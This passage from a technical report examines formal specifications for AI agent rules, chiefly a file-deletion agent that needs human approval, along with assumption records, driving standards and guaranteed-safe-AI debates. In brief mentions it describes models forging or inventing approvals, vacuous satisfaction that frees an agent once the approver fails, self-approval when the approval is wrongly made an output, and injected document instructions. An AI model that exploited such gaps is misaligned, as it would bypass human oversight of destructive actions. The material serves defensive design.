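2. The assumption must rule this out, so it is the negation, `¬F (req ∧ G ¬ok)`.
3. Moving the negation inwards gives `G (req → F ok)`. Every request is eventually followed by an approval.

This assumption is sufficient, because the agent can wait for the approval and delete the file at that step. It is also the weakest sufficient assumption about the inputs, because if a request never gets an approval, no choice of outputs can satisfy both rules.

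As with the bus arbiter, the order of moves matters. If the agent had to act before seeing `ok`, the specification would need an assumption that an approval stays valid for at least one more step.

### Adding a deadline

No finite log can refute `G (req → F ok)`, so an auditor could never establish that it had failed. A deadline solves this. Let `F≤10 p` mean that p holds now or at one of the next ten steps:

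```
Assumption:   G (req → F≤10 ok)
Rule 2:       G (req → F≤10 del)
```

Both formulas need the deadline. Without one on the approval, the environment could approve at step 11, and the specification would be unrealizable again. Without one on the deletion, an auditor could use the log to detect a slow approver but never an agent that put off deletions indefinitely.

Equal deadlines also leave no slack. If the approval arrives at step 10, the agent has to delete the file at that same step. A real agent would need a little longer, and the approval would have to remain valid in the meantime.

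### Keeping Rule 1 outside the implication

The usual form, in which assumptions imply guarantees, would make both rules depend on the approver being on time. The alternative is to make only Rule 2 conditional:

```
Inside:    G (req → F≤10 ok)  →  ( G (del → ok)  ∧  G (req → F≤10 del) )

Outside:   G (del → ok)  ∧  ( G (req → F≤10 ok)  →  G (req → F≤10 del) )
```

An auditor who applied the two versions to the same logs would get these results, provided that nothing else happens afterwards:

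| Log | Rule 1 inside | Rule 1 outside |
|---|---|---|
| Request at step 0, approval and deletion at step 4 | Correct | Correct |
| Request at step 0, approval at step 4, no deletion | Violation | Violation |
| Request at step 0, deletion at step 10, approval at step 12 | Correct | Violation |
| Request at step 0, no approval, no deletion | Correct | Correct |

The third row is the dangerous one. At step 10 the agent sees that there is still no approval, so the assumption is false and the whole implication is true whatever the agent does. From then on, it may delete that file and any other without approval. The specification is satisfied vacuously just when the human check has failed. The strict reading of GR(1) doesn't prevent this, because it also stops enforcing the system's step rules once the environment has broken one of its own step rules.

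Rule 1 doesn't need an assumption, because the agent sees `ok` and controls `del`. Any rule that the system can keep whatever the environment does should stand outside the implication, as long as the specification remains realizable. This specification remains realizable because the agent can satisfy it by deleting when a request is waiting and approval is present.

The second version still has a flaw. A single late approval releases the agent from Rule 2 permanently, so it could ignore every later request, even those approved at once. An engineer can avoid this by attaching the assumption to each request:

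```
G (del → ok)
G ((req ∧ F≤10 ok) → F≤10 del)
```

Now a late approval excuses the agent only from the delayed request. The specification is realizable without a separate assumption, but the company still relies on someone to approve requests. If nobody ever does, the agent obeys both formulas and deletes nothing. The realizability assumption has become a domain assumption, which the test can no longer reveal.

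### What the test takes for granted

The test treats `ok` as an on/off signal. Whether that signal means anything depends on several facts about the company, which Zave and Jackson would count as domain knowledge.

**A confirmation rule assumes that the approval comes from an informed person.** AWS warns that relying on people to approve agents' actions can lead to "approval fatigue". In the medical replay, the confirmation rule fired 416 times, and anyone who had to answer that many requests might stop reading them. A forged authorization can also mislead an agent, as it did in a few of Zhang's tests.

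Rule 1 works only if the approval is still current. If the software sets `ok` to true when somebody clicks a button and never resets it, one click satisfies Rule 1 for every later deletion. The formulas don't name files either, so an approval to delete one file would also cover the deletion of another. Even with file names, a colleague might add important data to a file five minutes after someone approves its deletion.

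**The agent cannot produce the approval.** The models that invented user identifiers were trying to produce something very similar to an approval. Dantas and colleagues compared seven systems and found that only one addressed whether credentials are genuine, and only partially. Cedar rules can at least distinguish where a value comes from. In AWS's example, the model supplies the size of the order, but the customer's status comes from a login token that the model can't alter. An approval should also come from a source that the model can't alter.

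If somebody mistakenly declares `ok` as an output, Rules 1 and 2 pass the realizability test without any assumption, because the agent can approve its own deletions. The pass can be a small warning, and an engineer who expected the test to fail should find out why it didn't.

The meaning of `del` also needs checking. An agent can destroy a file by overwriting it with blanks, or write a script that deletes it overnight. If the monitor recognises only the delete command, `del` stays false and the log records no violation. FORGE's condition about intercepting every action is meant to rule this out.

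### Errors between the English rule and the formula

Most rules start out in English, and a formula can be grammatical, consistent and wrong. "Delete files only after approval" could become any of these:

| Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|
| `G (del → ok)` | Approval is present at every deletion |
| `¬del W ok` | The agent deletes nothing before the first approval, but can delete anything afterwards |
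| `G (ok → F del)` | Every approval leads to a deletion, and deletions without approval are allowed |

None of the three is contradictory, so a check for contradictions would accept them all.

Language models now make few grammatical errors in such translations but many errors of meaning. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, OpenAI's GPT-4o described planning problems in a formal language. Of its descriptions, 96.1% were grammatical but only 24.8% were correct. The best specially trained model got 34.2% correct. GPT-4o is now an old model, and describing a whole planning problem is harder than translating one rule.

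In Zhan and colleagues' tests on household rules, GPT-5 made no grammatical errors, yet only 51.4% of its formulas were equivalent to the reference versions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 82.1%. GPT-5 got 99.3% of the rules about order right but only 36.7% of those about conditions that must always hold. Accuracy varies so much between kinds of rule that an auditor can learn little from an average score about the rule being checked.

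Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules. These rules caught 87.26% of risky code in new test cases and prevented a self-driving car from breaking the law in five of eight scenarios. The handwritten rules had prevented it in all eight.

Comparing a formula with a reference version is reliable, but a company that already had the correct formula wouldn't need a translation. *AutoCedar* (2026) tests whether a policy that passes automatically generated checks also matches what the English meant. Each of its 200 reference cases has a known answer because it began as a formal specification. A program produced the correct policy from that specification, and a language model wrote the English version from it. However, English written from a formula is probably clearer than the policies that companies write.

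Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the text has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. They say that the translation has no formal guarantee. It would also help to show the policy's owner short logs. For example, suppose somebody approves one deletion at step 1, and the agent deletes a second file at step 5 without approval. Asking the owner whether this is acceptable would show which of the first two formulas in the table fits the policy, without the owner having to read either.

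### A record for each assumption

None of these systems keeps a list of the facts that each rule relies on. An assumption record could do this. The record proposed below is not an existing standard, and its six fields follow from the failures described so far:

- A **formula** lets a program test whether the assumption is sufficient.
- A **plain meaning** lets somebody who knows the environment judge it.
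- **Evidence** is necessary because a valid proof doesn't show that its assumptions are true.
- An **owner** has to know when a change elsewhere affects the assumption. At Warsaw, an airline's handbook had used up most of the margin in the braking logic.
- A **monitor** detects a failure during operation, if the system has a suitable signal.
- An **action on failure** is necessary because a specification may demand nothing once an assumption is false.

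Stating `G (req → F≤10 ok)` in plain words exposes a mistake. The formula means that somebody approves every request within ten steps, so an approver who satisfied it would never refuse one and would be useless as a safeguard. The company needs an answer within ten steps, which may be a refusal. With a new input `no`, the assumption becomes `G (req → F≤10 (ok ∨ no))`. The version of Rule 2 that attaches the approval to each request already handles refusals, since it requires a deletion only after an approval.

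Two records for this agent might look like this, with invented entries and one step per minute:

| Field | Somebody answers in time | The approval is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | `G (req → F≤10 (ok ∨ no))` | None; the rules simply treat `ok` as an input |
| Plain meaning | The file's owner approves or refuses every request within ten minutes | Only the file's owner can approve its deletion, and only for the current version |
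| Evidence | Response times from March to May; the slowest was seven minutes | A test in which the agent tried to issue approvals itself and failed |
| Owner | Head of the records office | Head of IT security |
| Monitor | A timer for each request | A check of the approver's signature and the file version before each deletion |
| Action on failure | Keep the file and report the delay | Block the deletion and suspend the agent |

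An auditor can question each entry, for example by pointing out that the response times don't cover the summer holidays. The second assumption has no formula, so a record limited to what the logic can express would have left it out.

Such records take work to write and go out of date, and a long list of trivial assumptions could hide the important ones. It would make sense to start with assumptions whose failure could cause irreversible harm.

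### Assumptions about other road users

IEEE 2846, a standard for automated driving that the engineering association IEEE issued in 2022, covers part of this task. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian who might jump sideways into the road at any moment, which human drivers don't usually expect. If a car had to allow for this everywhere, "never hit a pedestrian" and "reach the destination" would be unrealizable together on many streets. That last point is this report's interpretation in terms of synthesis, not IEEE's.

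The standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave, with bounds on that behaviour. Developers must consider these assumptions when they build safety models for automated vehicles. According to IEEE (2024), a companion document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on choosing values for the assumptions in a particular situation, updating them as the situation develops and validating the choice. IEEE lists a 2025 amendment to the standard, so the set of assumptions can change.

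One of the companion document's approaches to validation is to analyse the safety model's output. This can show how a car would behave under an assumption but not whether pedestrians conform to it, so developers could be tempted to choose values that make their car perform well. IEEE cautions that following the companion document does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

A similar list for AI agents could cover how long approvers take, how often tools fail and whether outsiders can write to the documents an agent reads. It would need a different standard of caution because, while pedestrians rarely study a car's assumptions in order to break them, people who hide instructions in documents will look for the behaviour that a developer thought unlikely.

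### Proofs that state their scope

Software offers an easier case, because engineers can define much of the environment. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope:

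- The proofs cover 239 entry points, which are places where a test program passes data into a library.
- They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes.
- They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

Within those limits, the programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. A developer who wants to pass in a 100-megabyte file, or call a function that no entry point reaches, can tell that the proof doesn't apply. The size limit is also easy to monitor, since a program can measure a file before opening it.

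The model of the processor and operating system is harder to check. If a real chip behaves differently from the model, the proof remains valid but the program might crash. Relying on this model is still much safer than relying on most of the assumptions in earlier examples, such as those about mines, pedestrians and office managers, because chip designers try to make their products behave as documented.

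### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to AI systems that act in the world. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others set out the idea in 2024 under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Their co-authors include Sanjit Seshia, who had earlier proposed deriving assumptions that a system can monitor. The approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
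- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Putting all the environment assumptions in the world model would make them explicit. An auditor could then examine the model, dispute parts of it and see which conclusions depend on those parts. That would improve on agent rules that rely on an approver without mentioning one.

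Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof about a model gives no strong guarantee about the physical world. In his view, the most serious threats involve systems too complex to model, such as the human body, and nobody could measure their starting conditions accurately enough.

Supporters can reply that a world model only has to permit everything that might happen, not predict exactly what will. The mine-pump specification does this by letting the water rise at any time. But the more behaviour a model permits, the fewer tasks any system can guarantee to complete safely, which is the problem of realizability, even though the model is more likely to include what really happens. The disagreement is therefore about whether a given task has a model broad enough to include what really happens and still narrow enough for a safe system to exist.

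Engineers can probably write an adequate environment model for the deletion agent's Rule 1. The model needs only a reliable approval signal and control over every route to deletion, and engineers can build both. The critics have the stronger case at present on the rule "never help anyone cause serious harm". An environment model for that rule would have to cover what people do with the agent's answers, and no standard comparable to IEEE 2846 sets bounds on that.

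Supporters also expect AI to do much of the modelling and proving. Anthropic's proofs support the expectation about proving, since verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, once took 20 person-years. They are weaker evidence about modelling, because processors and operating systems already have detailed documentation. An AI system could draft a model of a hospital or a power grid, but people would still have to check it against the real hospital or grid.
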